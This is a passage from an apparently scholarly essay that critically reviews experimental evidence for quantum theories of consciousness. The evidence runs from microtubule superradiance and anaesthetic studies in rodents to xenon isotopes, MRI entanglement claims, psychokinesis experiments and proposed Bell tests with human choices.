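Defenders of Penrose and Hameroff's theory most often cite experiments that expose microtubules to ultraviolet light. Microtubules are made of the protein tubulin, which contains the amino acid tryptophan. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as a faint glow. When many tryptophans sit close together, they can share one absorbed photon in a superposition, and the group can then emit it much faster than a single tryptophan would, an effect called superradiance.

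Faster emission should make the glow brighter. An excited tryptophan either emits light, at a rate Γ, or loses its energy in other ways, at a rate Γₙ. The share of absorbed photons that it re-emits, called the quantum yield, is

yield = Γ / (Γ + Γₙ)

so the yield goes up if Γ rises and Γₙ stays the same.

In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues measured the yield of free tryptophan, of tubulin dimers (the two-part units of a microtubule) and of whole microtubules. They used tubulin purified from pig brains and dissolved in a salt solution, and averaged the measurements from five fresh solutions of each sample.

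| Sample | Yield with 280 nm light | Yield with 295 nm light |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Tubulin dimers | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Microtubules | 17.6% | 14.7% |

The second wavelength is a useful check because tryptophan is almost the only amino acid that absorbs it. Microtubules glowed more brightly than dimers at both wavelengths, as superradiance would produce. But the team did not measure how quickly the light was emitted, and a lower Γₙ would also raise the yield. In the paper's simulation of a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules, the brightest state emits about 3,600 times faster than a single tryptophan. Adding random energy differences of the size expected at room temperature reduces this to about 20 times.

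Gassab and Craddock (2026) partially repeated the experiment in *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, with less clear results. Microtubules scatter light, so less light passes through the sample than absorption alone would explain, and the calculated yield depends on how one corrects for this. With and without the correction, the yield at 280 nanometres rose by between 6 and 47 per cent when dimers joined into microtubules. At 295 nanometres, the result ranged from a fall of 59 per cent to a rise of 13 per cent, so the direction of the change was uncertain.

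Their simulations, which accounted for protein movement, predicted a rise of about 5 per cent. Babcock's group had measured 66 per cent at 280 nanometres and 35 per cent at 295. If the simulations are roughly right, superradiance accounts for only a small part of the measured rise. Gassab and Craddock say the rest could have ordinary causes, such as a change in the tryptophans' surroundings when dimers join, or errors from scattered or reabsorbed light.

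It is reasonable to think that tryptophans in microtubules share energy to some extent, and this may well be a quantum effect, but it has no known role in nerve cells. The experiment used ultraviolet light from a lamp, whereas the only light available inside the brain is the extremely faint glow that living cells give off. Babcock's group calls it a "tantalizing possibility" that nerve fibres guide light between groups of tryptophans, but did not test this in neurons.

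In another experiment, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, Kalra and colleagues found that absorbed energy travels about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, and that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shorten this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. Defenders of the theory take this as evidence that anaesthetics suppress quantum effects. The researchers suggested that the drugs change how the surrounding material weakens electrical forces between tryptophans. Many molecules that bind to tubulin might do that, whether or not they are anaesthetics. Even without the drugs, the energy travels less than the length of a single tubulin dimer, which is about 8 nanometres.

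Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported that vibrations in the microtubules of cultured neurons influence when the cells fire, which, if correct, is evidence that microtubules affect signalling. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, call this important support for the theory but say that other researchers still need to establish how reproducible the vibrations are and whether they meet its quantum conditions. Classical objects such as wine glasses also vibrate at definite frequencies, so a definite frequency doesn't show that a vibration is quantum. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* was still arguing for direct measurements of quantum coherence in microtubules.

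### Rats, mice and a microtubule drug

Anaesthetics allow a test that involves consciousness itself. If they work by disturbing quantum states in microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and measured the time until it failed to get up within 30 seconds of being turned on its back. Each rat had three to six sessions before an injection of epothilone B and eight to eleven afterwards. The people doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug.

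After the injection, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex, and seven of the eight were slower. The difference was 1.9 standard deviations (p = 0.0016), which is very large for a study of this kind.

The weakness is that the drug sessions always came after the control sessions. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, and then they take longer to go under. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most 40 of the 69 seconds. But their own data make that estimate look too low:

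- Four other rats never received the drug. After about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia they also took 69 seconds longer than at the start.
- When those four rats resumed after a 41-day break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day. The times of the drugged rats rose at the same rate after the injection.
- Without eight unusual measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drug's effect runs from 13 to 43 seconds, so it includes the 40 seconds that tolerance might explain.

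The undrugged rats took much longer to show their 69-second increase, so the drug may still have had an effect. A control group given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have made this much easier to judge.

The study closest to a replication used such a control. In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned male mice to receive saline or one of several drugs for two to five weeks. They then raised the isoflurane concentration in steps of 0.1 per cent to find the level at which half the mice could no longer right themselves. Each group had 11 or 12 mice, and the testers did not know which treatment each mouse had received.

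| Drug | Action on microtubules | Isoflurane needed with drug | Isoflurane needed with saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises them | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug the rats received, also reaches the brain, but it made the mice easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the result in rats. Vinblastine, which has the opposite action on microtubules, had almost the same effect as epothilone D. Paclitaxel's effect fit the prediction, but it was slight, and little of the drug reaches the brain.

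The two studies differed in species, drug and dosing, so the mouse results do not refute the rat result, but they do not confirm it either. Yet Ma and Wang write that the mouse study "broadly replicated" the effects in rats, and *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that did the rat study, says the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. The mouse results do support that general claim, although the control mice received plain saline without the solvents used for the drugs. But drugs that increase sensitivity do not support a theory that predicts resistance.

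The evidence from people is no clearer. A 2015 study of breast cancer surgery found that patients who had previously taken taxanes, a family of drugs that includes paclitaxel, had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first incision and needed more painkillers, but did not need more anaesthetic.

Even an unambiguous result would show only that microtubules matter for anaesthesia. Microtubules carry supplies to synapses, so a drug that alters them could affect nerve signals without any quantum effect. Khan and colleagues accept that classical theories of consciousness could accommodate their finding, although they note that researchers have traced isoflurane's effect on synapses to other proteins. Anaesthetics also affect microtubules through known chemistry. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes how they can add phosphate groups to tau, a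 protein that helps hold microtubules together.

### One target or many

Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, makes a broader argument for microtubules in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). The strength of an anaesthetic gas closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil, a relation called the Meyer–Overton correlation that holds over several orders of magnitude. Doses of different gases also add up, so half a dose of isoflurane plus half a dose of cyclopropane has the effect of one full dose, even though isoflurane strongly activates the brain's GABA receptors, which quiet nerve cells, and cyclopropane barely affects them. Wiest infers that the gases probably share one main target, and proposes microtubules because a computer model of how anaesthetics bind to tubulin reproduces the Meyer–Overton correlation.

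The correlation suggests that anaesthetics act in oily places. Many proteins have oily pockets, so the correlation doesn't show that anaesthetics act on tubulin in particular. Doses also don't have to act on the same molecule to add up. Scientific Frontline's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* (2026) reports an MIT study of three anaesthetics that act on neurons in different ways. All three disrupted the brain's balance between stability and excitability, and its activity became increasingly unstable until consciousness was lost. If that is how anaesthesia works in general, two drugs with different targets could each push the brain part of the way.

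There is also better evidence for some other targets. Mice without working GABA receptors partly resist isoflurane, as Wiest acknowledges. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* describes a more precise test on a protein that releases calcium inside cells. Changing one amino acid made the protein insensitive to isoflurane, and mice with that change were harder to anaesthetise. Nobody has done the equivalent for tubulin by altering only the place where anaesthetics bind.

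Wiest adds that anaesthetic gases also slow single-celled organisms and plants, which have microtubules but no neurons. This is consistent with the gases acting on a target found in all cells. But it weakens the link to consciousness, because a gas that stops a plant from moving may be disrupting something cells need whether or not the organism is conscious.

### Xenon isotopes

Xenon is an anaesthetic even though it hardly reacts with anything. Its isotopes have the same electrons and almost the same mass, but some have nuclear spin and others do not. In 2018 Li, Lu and colleagues gave four isotopes to four groups of mice. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, list the concentrations at which half the mice could no longer right themselves within ten seconds:

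| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% ± 5 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% ± 5 |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105% ± 7 |

The xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were about 30 per cent less potent. Mass is an unlikely explanation, because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ clearly in potency although their masses differ by less than 1 per cent, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 have nearly the same potency despite a larger difference in mass. The two highest concentrations leave no room for oxygen at normal pressure, so they must come from extrapolation or from a pressurised chamber.

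This is the most interesting result, because a property of the nucleus that normally has no influence on chemistry seems to change how easily an animal loses consciousness. But it needs to be replicated. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024), which builds on the result, still qualifies it with "if confirmed" six years later.

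If xenon isotopes with nuclear spin do differ in anesthetic potency from those without it, one explanation involves no entanglement between distant parts of the brain. Some chemical reactions briefly create a radical pair, two molecules with one unpaired electron each. The spins of these electrons switch between singlet and triplet states, and their state when they react determines which product forms. A nearby nucleus with spin acts as a tiny magnet and changes the switching. Smith and colleagues modeled such a reaction with xenon taking part, and their model can reproduce the measured potencies.

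*Magnetic field effects in biology* adds two pieces of evidence about how xenon works. Luca Turin's group detected signals from electron spins in fruit flies when xenon anaesthetised them, which fits the radical-pair idea. Nicholas Franks and colleagues found an ordinary pharmacological mechanism: xenon blocks NMDA receptors, which nerve cells use to excite one another, by competing with glycine for a binding site. The two mechanisms could work together if a spin-dependent reaction affected how well xenon blocks the receptor.

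Radical pairs are a real quantum effect, and on this account they would help determine whether an animal is awake. They would do this by changing the rate of a chemical reaction, as any drug does. The isotope would be a physical cause that changed the chances of a physical event, as we would expect if probabilistic closure holds.

### Lithium, calcium and Fisher's proposal

Fisher's theory, in which entangled phosphorus nuclei in Posner molecules influence when nerve cells release transmitter, also predicts that isotopes of the same element should have different effects. Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, might replace some of the calcium in Posner molecules. Ma and Wang report that lithium-6 and lithium-7 had different effects on animals made hyperactive with ketamine, a standard model of mania.

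Mass is a much more serious rival explanation here than with xenon, because lithium-7 is about 17 per cent heavier than lithium-6. In 2023 a team found subtle differences in how calcium phosphate forms in the presence of the two isotopes and attributed them to zero-point energy, the vibrational energy that a molecule keeps even at absolute zero and that depends on the mass of its atoms. This is also a quantum effect, but it doesn't involve entanglement or the spin of phosphorus. The isotopes could also have different effects because cells absorb them at different speeds.

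A 2020 experiment by Chen and colleagues counted against Fisher's proposal. They injected a calcium-binding substance into the fluid-filled spaces of mouse brains, and the mice became more deeply anaesthetised. Adding calcium reversed this. They used either calcium-40, which has no nuclear spin, or calcium-43, which does. If Fisher is right that spinless calcium protects the phosphorus, calcium-43 should have been less effective at reversing the change. The team found no significant difference between the two.

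They say in the title of their paper that this refutes the idea of consciousness based on entangled phosphorus. That claim is too strong, since calcium has many functions in the brain, and a small effect on transmitter release might not show up in a measure as coarse as the depth of anaesthesia. It also isn't clear that the injected calcium ended up in Posner molecules. Ma and Wang conclude that nobody has directly observed entangled nuclear spins in an identified Posner molecule, in a test tube or in an animal, so the first step in Fisher's proposed chain still lacks direct evidence.

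### A signal in the brain scanner

In *Cardiac-evoked long-range quantum entanglement in the conscious brain* (2018), Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez claim to have seen signs of entanglement in living people. MRI scanners detect the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Kerskens and López Pérez scanned 40 people aged 18 to 46 with settings meant to suppress the usual signal. After each heartbeat, a different signal appeared across the brain and lasted about 270 ± 180 milliseconds. They identified it as zero-quantum coherence, a relation between the "up-down" and "down-up" states of pairs of spins.

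In the version of their paper published in 2022, Kerskens and López Pérez borrowed an argument from proposed tests of quantum gravity. If two quantum systems become entangled only through a third thing, the third thing cannot be classical. They reason that if some brain process entangles the spins in water, that process must be non-classical. They also reported that the MRI signal they took as evidence of entanglement faded when people fell asleep, and a follow-up study found that it varied with performance on a short-term memory test.

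The argument depends on the signal showing entanglement, not just coherence. Zero-quantum coherence also occurs in ordinary liquids, because distant spins affect each other magnetically. Kerskens and López Pérez say the signal from any classical fluid would be too weak for their method to detect. But in a 3-tesla scanner at body temperature, only about ten more hydrogen nuclei in every million point along the field than against it, so the spins are almost completely random. In 1999 Samuel Braunstein and colleagues proved that states sufficiently close to random cannot be entangled, and used this to question whether magnetic resonance experiments with small groups of spins had produced any entanglement.

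W. S. Warren, who had helped to work out the theory of these coherences in liquids, published a criticism of the claim. According to Ma and Wang's summary, he argued that each heartbeat moves blood, fluid and the brain itself, which could produce a similar signal, and that small changes to the scanner's settings can also create or remove such signals. The heartbeat explanation fits the timing, since the 2018 paper reports that the signal broke down when blood began to flow out through a large vein at the top of the head. Sleep and ageing also affect the circulation, so a link with wakefulness or memory would not prove that the signal comes from the mind's activity.

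Kerskens and López Pérez replied that they had controlled for such effects, and called for other centres to check the result. Wiest objects that Warren offered no classical account of the signal. Ma and Wang report that Warren did name possible classical causes, though naming a cause does not show that it produces a signal of the right size and shape. Ma and Wang found no independent replication by April 2026. They suggest scanning a container of liquid with the same settings, which should produce no signal if the brain is responsible, and scanning people under deep anaesthesia. Both tests seem feasible, and it is surprising that such a dramatic claim has gone so long without them.

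### Looking for collapse under a mountain

Penrose and Hameroff's theory also makes a claim about physics in general, that gravity causes quantum states to collapse. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed an equation for this kind of collapse. In it, the process keeps jolting particles at random, which makes charged particles emit radiation, as in the GRW theory. The amount of radiation depends on R₀, the length over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. The smaller R₀ is, the more radiation there should be.

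In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain blocks most cosmic rays. They did not find the predicted excess. Their result implies that R₀ is at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, roughly ten times the value given by Penrose's suggested method of calculating it in a crystal.

This matters to Penrose and Hameroff because the gravitational energy E that sets their collapse time shrinks as R₀ grows. If a nucleus of mass m is in two places a distance d apart, and d is much smaller than R₀, then roughly

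E ≈ G m² d² / R₀³

where G is the gravitational constant. In the example of a billion tubulins collapsing after half a second, both d and R₀ are about the size of a nucleus, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. If R₀ must be about 20,000 times larger, E falls by a factor of 20,000³, or about 10¹³. To collapse in the same time, the brain would need some 10²² tubulins. According to Ma and Wang, it contains about 10¹⁹. A larger d would increase E, but then the nearby ions would destroy the superposition sooner. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues worked through several versions and concluded that the theory was highly implausible if collapse follows Diósi's equation.

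*Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) argues that the experiment rules out a version of the theory that Penrose and Hameroff never held. Penrose does not accept Diósi's equation and does not expect collapse to produce radiation. This defence is fair, but it leaves the theory without an equation for how collapse happens, and so with fewer ways to test it. Even if the detector had found radiation, that would have been evidence about collapse in matter generally, including the detector's own germanium, and not evidence of consciousness.

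### What neuroscientists make of it

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studied consciousness, and the physicist Klaus Hepp set out the standard objection in a 2006 *Nature* essay, *Quantum mechanics in the brain*. They argued that nerve cells communicate through impulses and chemical transmitters, each involving thousands of ions or molecules, and that these processes destroy any delicate quantum state, so a cell can send and receive only classical information. They saw no need for quantum computation to explain what brains do.

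Koch and Hepp's point about impulses does not apply to radical pairs, which, if they matter in the brain, would affect chemistry inside a cell without any quantum state having to pass between cells. It still applies to theories in which one quantum state spans many cells. *What is quantum biology?*, a 2026 survey, treats it as an open question whether quantum effects matter in living things over distances much larger than a few nanometres.

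Another long-standing criticism is that microtubules exist in all sorts of cells, including plant cells and cells in parts of the brain that do not contribute to what we experience. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* attributes this argument to Bernard Baars and David Edelman. Large-scale activity of the cortex and thalamus distinguishes conscious from unconscious states. The same review calls quantum hypotheses about the brain "largely theoretical".

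Schmeidel, in *Wellesley team's new research on anesthesia unlocks important clues*, writes that most researchers favour classical models of consciousness and a minority think it must be quantum. This is probably right, since Wiest's own college published the article to announce the rat study and is unlikely to play down support for the quantum view. Ma and Wang are more sympathetic than many critics and think several of the proposals deserve proper tests, but they conclude that no quantum approach is convincing on all three of their criteria: whether it is physically feasible, whether it explains experience, and whether experiments can distinguish it from classical alternatives.

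Wiest gives the most thorough recent defence. Besides the experiments, Wiest cites research showing that the mathematics of quantum probability describes some human judgements well. For example, people answer two questions differently depending on their order, much as measuring an electron's spin vertically and then horizontally gives different statistics from measuring it in the reverse order. This success in modelling choices is not evidence about what the brain is made of. Wiest acknowledges that classical networks of neurons might produce the same patterns, but doubts that such explanations are plausible or general.

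The defence is mainly philosophical. Wiest argues that in classical physics a tornado has no effects as a whole, because it does nothing beyond what its air molecules do to their neighbours, and that the same would be true of a conscious state made of classical parts. An entangled state does have effects as a whole, so if consciousness belongs to an entangled state of microtubules, evolution could have favoured it. This resembles Gambini and Pullin's answer to the combination problem. But a physicalist can reply that a tornado does destroy houses, and that something can be a cause even if its parts produce all of its effects.

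Wiest's theory gives a non-physical mind no causal role, because it allows no causal interaction between a brain state's mental and physical properties. The state as a whole has effects, and the feeling accompanies it. Wiest grants that consciousness could bias collapse, since quantum physics is not causally closed, but prefers a theory in which it does not. So even if every experiment cited in the defence held up, interactionists would have no new evidence for their view.

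Koch has since become more open to quantum ideas and co-wrote the 2024 paper with Neven and colleagues. They conjecture that a conscious experience arises when a superposition forms, whereas Penrose connects it with the collapse. They propose linking a person's brain to a second quantum system so that the two share one quantum state, and then asking whether the person's experience becomes richer. The xenon experiment is the starting point because it might reveal which parts of the brain could be linked this way. Nobody yet knows how to make the link, and it would work only if something in the brain can hold a quantum state long enough to share it.

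## Direct tests of whether minds affect quantum outcomes

The simplest way to test whether minds affect quantum outcomes is to have people try to influence them and count the results. Researchers have done this since the 1960s with devices that turn quantum events into random ones and zeros, and they call the supposed influence micro-psychokinesis. If people who wish for ones get more of them than the Born rule predicts, that is evidence that something about those people changed the odds of a physical event outside their bodies.

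### Random-number generators

Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller (2006), in *Examining psychokinesis*, combined 380 studies that looked for a correlation between people's intentions and the output of random number generators. The overall effect was statistically significant but very small. Results varied greatly, and small studies tended to find much larger effects than big ones.

Selective publication would produce the same pattern. To count as significant, a small study needs a larger deviation from an even split than a large one does. If significant results are more likely to be published, small published studies will show bigger effects even if nobody influences the bits. Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller simulated this kind of selection and found that it could in principle produce everything they had seen. Defenders of psychokinesis replied that the real influence on each bit might be weaker in larger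 studies. That is possible, but such an effect would be very hard to distinguish from no effect.

Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch (2018), in *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, tested 12,571 people in Germany, Spain and Italy, who took part from their own computers. Participants first listened to a recording meant to make them relaxed and optimistic. A device in Munich then sent photons one at a time towards a partly reflecting mirror, which gave each photon an even chance of going either way. In each of 100 trials, a photon's path determined whether the participant got a pleasant picture with a harmonious chord or an unpleasant picture with a dissonant one. The researchers expected optimistic participants to receive pleasant pictures more than half the time.

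On average, 50.02 per cent of the pictures were pleasant. Over nearly 1.26 million trials, that is about 250 more pleasant pictures than an even split, which is less than the standard deviation of about 560 expected by chance. An average influence larger than about a tenth of a percentage point is therefore unlikely.

The researchers reported a Bayes factor of 10.07 in favour of no effect, meaning that their data were about ten times more probable if there was no influence than if there was one of roughly the size they had allowed for. They had assumed beforehand that a real influence was as likely to be above half a percentage point as below it, so the Bayes factor provides little evidence about influences a hundred times smaller.

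Maier and colleagues checked the data about once a week and planned to stop when the Bayes factor reached 10 in either direction. Several times during the study, the excess of pleasant pictures was large enough to pass an ordinary significance test. A researcher who used that test and stopped at one of those points could have published a positive result.

Looking back at the data, they noticed that the excess had risen and fallen in waves, which were faster than those in a control run with no participants. They suggested that a mental influence and an opposing process might together produce such waves, but did not count this as evidence. In a commentary on *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, Grote (2018) shuffled the participants' results into a random order 1,000 times and fitted the same kind of curve to each. Of the fits at least as good as the original, about a third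 had faster waves than the original, so chance could explain the pattern.

### Attention and the double slit

Dean Radin, of the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California, has looked for a different effect. The striped pattern in a double-slit experiment fades if something records which slit each photon went through. If paying attention to the apparatus amounts to a very weak measurement, it should make the stripes fade slightly.

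Radin, Michel and colleagues (2012), in *Consciousness and the Double-Slit Interference Pattern*, asked 137 people to alternate between directing their attention towards the apparatus and away from it, for 15 to 30 seconds at a time. Over 250 sessions, the measure of interference fell by 4.36 standard deviations when people attended to the apparatus. Chance would produce such a fall about six times in a million. Another 250 sessions with nobody present showed no effect.

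One of the funders of that work commissioned a replication. Radin collected the data without knowing which results belonged to which condition, and Walleczek and von Stillfried analysed them separately in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness* (2019). Each of the 10,000 trials compared two 30-second periods. In half the trials, a participant followed instructions to concentrate or relax, and in the other half the apparatus ran the same sequence with nobody there. Radin had predicted that the light measure would be lower during concentration, whichever period came first. Neither order gave a significant difference with participants present, but the trials labelled "concentrate, then relax" showed the predicted drop with nobody there (p = 0.021).

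Walleczek and von Stillfried concluded that the method can produce a false effect that looks exactly like a real one. Radin's group objected that one such result is unsurprising among eight comparisons. In their *Response* (2020), Walleczek and von Stillfried answered that each comparison had tested its own prediction, fixed in advance. The objection still has merit, because across the four comparisons with nobody present, chance alone would produce at least one difference of that size, in either direction, about one time in six. The false effect is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the apparatus. Radin's group also claimed a positive result from another statistical test, but Walleczek and von Stillfried say Radin added that test years after completing the planned analysis.

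The failure to find the predicted effect is more important, but it has a limitation too. Radin's group had estimated the effect of attention on the light at about 0.001 per cent. The standard error for one of the comparisons without participants was 0.0085 per cent, more than eight times as large. The experimenters would have needed nearly 300 times as many trials to reduce that error to half the size of the claimed effect. The replication was therefore too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.001 per cent or to rule one out.

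Radin's group also ran a version in which people logged in to the apparatus over the internet, with a computer logging in as a control. Tremblay (2019), in *Independent re-analysis of alleged mind-matter interaction in double-slit experimental data*, found that the original statistical procedure discarded extreme values at the wrong stage, which produces too many false positives. After Tremblay corrected this, the shifts were still in the predicted direction but no longer statistically significant. The result also depended on the stripe examined, and for one stripe the sessions without a human participant showed a significant shift. A *Correction* (2021) explains a similar mistake in Tremblay's first version. Pallikari, in *Did Attention Really Collapse the Photon Wavefunction?*, traces the 2012 result to a displacement in the computed spectrum of the light, consistent with an error in data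 processing.

For the latest attempt, *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (2025), Radin recruited 47 people experienced in focusing their attention and gave each an apparatus. The combined data supported none of his three preregistered hypotheses. An exploratory analysis found that interference declined while people watched. That decline may deserve its own test, but earlier double-slit results also looked strongest in unplanned analyses.

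### What these results exclude

The random-number studies make it unlikely that ordinary people, in an ordinary state of mind, noticeably bias a separate quantum device. Maier and colleagues did not test deliberate effort, because they did not ask anyone to influence the pictures. But in an earlier experiment, three laboratories asked 227 people to try to influence the outcomes of more than two million trials, and failed to reproduce a well-known positive result.

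An average can also hide influences that cancel out, for example if some people attract pleasant pictures and others repel them. People's scores would then vary more than expected by chance. The standard deviation expected by chance is 5.00 percentage points, and Maier and colleagues found 5.06. The excess is slightly less than two standard errors, so it is not good evidence that individuals differ.

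None of this counts against a mind that acts only in its own brain. Descartes, Eccles, and Gambini and Pullin all try to explain how a feeling could move the cook's arm, which doesn't require the cook to affect a photon in Munich. On Gambini and Pullin's theory, the inner side of the photon and the device would determine where the photon went, and a participant's mood would not affect it, so they should expect the result Maier and colleagues found.

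A positive result would have shown that the Born rule is false for those photons, but not that the mind is non-physical. A participant's brain is a physical object, and it might have affected the device through some unknown physical influence. Probabilistic closure could then still be true, with the brain's state among the physical facts that determine the probabilities.

A test of interactionism would have to compare the calculated odds of a quantum event inside a nerve cell with what happens when the person makes a decision. Nobody can do this yet, and the proposals below are different attempts to get around the problem.

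### Human choices in a Bell experiment

The physicist Lucien Hardy proposes a Bell experiment in which people choose what to measure, to look for minds that physics does not govern. In a Bell experiment, a source sends one of two entangled particles to station A and the other to station B. Each station can measure its particle in one of two ways, called settings, and each result is +1 or −1.

Suppose each result depends only on the setting at its own station and on information that the particles carried from the source. Let A₁ and A₂ be the results that A's particle would give for the two settings, and B₁ and B₂ the results for B's. Then

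A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2 for every pair, and the average cannot exceed 2. This limit is a Bell inequality. Quantum theory predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have violated Bell inequalities many times.

The derivation of Bell's inequality fails if A's setting can affect the result at B. Experimenters therefore change the settings while the particles are in flight, so late that a signal from A travelling at the speed of light could not reach B before the measurement there. But Hardy (2017), in *Proposal to use Humans to switch settings in a Bell experiment*, points out that the machines that change the settings may be deterministic. An earlier state of the machine would then determine A's setting, and information about that state could already have reached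 B. Even a quantum random-number generator might have deterministic physics underneath.

If human choices come from a mind outside the physical world, they would not follow from any earlier physical state. Hardy's hypothesis is that the results of a Bell experiment will obey the Bell inequality when people control the settings, although they violate it when machines do. A clear difference between the two cases would contradict quantum theory and suggest that people are special. Hardy thinks such a result very unlikely, but says that Descartes's kind of dualism would be a natural explanation for it.

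The plan is to put the stations about 100 kilometres apart, with about 100 people at each end wearing headsets that record the brain's electrical activity. These signals would switch the settings. Light takes a third of a millisecond to cover 100 kilometres, so people at both ends would have to cause a switch within that time. If each person caused one switch a second, both ends would switch in time for only about one pair of particles in 900, which is why the experiment needs so many people.

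Timing is a difficulty because a single nerve impulse lasts about three times as long as light takes to travel between the stations. If a mind acts on a few nerve cells, and the effect takes ten milliseconds to show up in the headset, information about the act could travel 3,000 kilometres before the setting changed. To rule out a signal between the stations, they would have to be much further apart, or the mind would have to affect the recorded signal almost immediately.

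A result that agreed with quantum theory would also be weak evidence about the mind, because physicalists expect it, and so do interactionists who accept quantum theory's predictions for entangled particles. The experiment tests the combined hypothesis that physics without minds is local and deterministic and that minds are not bound by that physics.

In 1989, Hardy first wrote about using human choices to switch the settings in a Bell test, but referees rejected the papers. In the later Big Bell Test, members of the public chose settings over the internet, but early enough for information about their choices to reach both stations before the measurements. When Hardy published his plan in 2017, nobody had used human choices to switch the settings while the particles were in flight. In 2026, Kent listed a related test among those still to be done, in which widely separated people would observe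 the results instead of choosing the settings.

### Quantum computers and brain tissue

Kent also supports looking for anomalous outputs from quantum computers. Hartmut Neven, Peter Read and Tobias Rees proposed this in 2021 as a test of what James's argument implies. If feelings affect matter, and a quantum computer has some simple form of feeling, its results might depart from the Born rule. An experimenter would run the same program many times and compare the frequency of each output with its calculated probability. Only a repeatable difference that the machine's ordinary errors could not explain would count as evidence. In 2026 Kent still described such searches as proposals.

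Comparing a quantum computer's outputs with the predictions of quantum theory is easy only for small machines, because a machine with 100 quantum bits, or qubits, has about 10³⁰ possible outputs. For large machines, an experimenter could run a program forwards and then in reverse. Quantum theory predicts that the machine will return to its starting state, so the experimenter doesn't have to calculate the probabilities in between. But even if these tests clearly found no anomalies, we could draw conclusions about brains only if quantum computers have feelings.

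*Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, on which Neven also worked, sets out steps toward linking a brain with a quantum processor. The first is to connect two qubits only through biological material, such as a microtubule, a nerve cell or a brain organoid, which is a cluster of brain tissue grown from stem cells. If the qubits became entangled, the material between them could not be classical, by the reasoning that Kerskens and López Pérez applied to the brain. This would be a real achievement, but it would not show that the material is conscious, since glass can also transmit entanglement carried by light.

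Neven and colleagues also plan to repeat the xenon experiment on organoids and fruit flies. Their organoids are two to three millimetres across and contain about 100,000 nerve cells. If xenon isotopes with and without nuclear spin affected the organoids' electrical activity differently, this would support the result in mice. For fruit flies, they would measure the pressure at which each isotope stops the flies moving. According to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, these experiments have not yet produced results.

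The final step would concern mental causation. With a person's brain linked to the processor, the researchers would ask how the person felt and then measure the qubits. If states that go with pleasant feelings turned up more often than states that go with unpleasant ones, the person might be influencing the outcome. But the two kinds of state need not be equally probable to begin with. To be evidence of influence, the pleasant states would have to turn up more often than their Born probabilities, which nobody could calculate for a system that included part of a brain.

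Neven and colleagues suggest that free choices may go undetected because no possible computer could calculate the odds for a system described by about 100 qubits. But the odds exist even if nobody can calculate them, and a mind that changed them would still violate the Born rule.

In the abstract of his talk *Can non-random collapses of the wavefunction enable libertarian free will?*, Yair Pinto, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, suggests that some collapses in the human cortex are not random, and that this may allow a person to be the ultimate cause of their own actions. He says that the idea can be tested but does not describe an experiment. A convincing test would have to identify the collapses, calculate the odds of their outcomes, and show that the outcomes followed the person's choices more closely than those odds allow. Researchers have not yet identified a collapse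 in the cortex that they could use for such a test.

### A consequence for digital machines

Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig argued in 2023 that if consciousness affects how physical systems behave, today's artificial intelligence is not conscious. They assume that consciousness is dynamically relevant, meaning that a conscious system changes over time differently than it would if it followed only physical laws that leave out consciousness. They also assume that engineers design and test computer chips to follow prescribed steps and suppress any deviation. Consciousness could not change the behavior of a chip that does exactly what its design prescribes, so if consciousness always makes a difference where it occurs, the chip is not conscious.

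Neven and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in another way. They conjecture that experience requires quantum superposition, so they suspect that ordinary computers can be intelligent but never conscious.

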